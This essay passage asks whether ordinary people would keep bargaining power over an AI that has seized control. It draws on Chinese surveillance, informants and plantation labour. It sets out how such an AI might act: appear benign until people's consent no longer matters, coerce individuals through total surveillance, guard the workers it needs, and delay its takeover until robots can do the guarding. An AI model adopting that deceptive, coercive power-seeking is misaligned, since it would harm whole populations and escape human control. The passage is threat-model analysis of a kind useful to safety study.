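There is a good case that the population would be as decisive as before. Pei considers China's surveillance system more capable than any other dictatorship's, past or present, yet it still uses millions of informants. A new AI ruler would have no party or nation behind it, and almost everyone would have a reason to oppose it. Its power lines would cross long stretches of land that it could not patrol, and people living nearby could cut them. To find the saboteurs, it would need their neighbours to inform on them. It could threaten the neighbours, but it would need guards to carry out the threats, and those guards would live among the same people. If enough of the population refused to inform or make repairs, the AI would control very little.

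Others would expect this dependence to be temporary. Until machines reach what Cotra calls adequacy in making chips and electricity, a long enough strike could shut an AI down. After that, the strikers might run out of food before the AI shut down. Every robot people helped build would reduce their leverage. An AI that understood this would have good reason to treat people well until it no longer needed them, so they might not notice when their consent stopped mattering.

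An AI might also need people's labour for years without ever needing their consent. Plantation owners extracted work for centuries from enslaved people who had every reason to hate them. Occupiers have had to bargain because they could not see what most people were doing, but an AI might watch everyone and make each person a separate offer or threat. The Chinese studies fit this view, since local governments with better surveillance did less to please the population and faced less unrest. An AI could let the technicians it needed live well under guard, while most other people would have nothing it wanted. It could also wait to seize power until it had machines to do the guarding.

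The population seems most likely to regain only part of its influence, although this is a judgement about something that has never happened. Surveillance has not yet replaced informers, and robots cannot yet replace most repair crews, so an AI that took control soon would probably have to bargain with some people. It would have the strongest reason to do so with power workers, chip technicians and guards. Everyone else's leverage would depend largely on whether those workers still lived among them and cared what happened to them.
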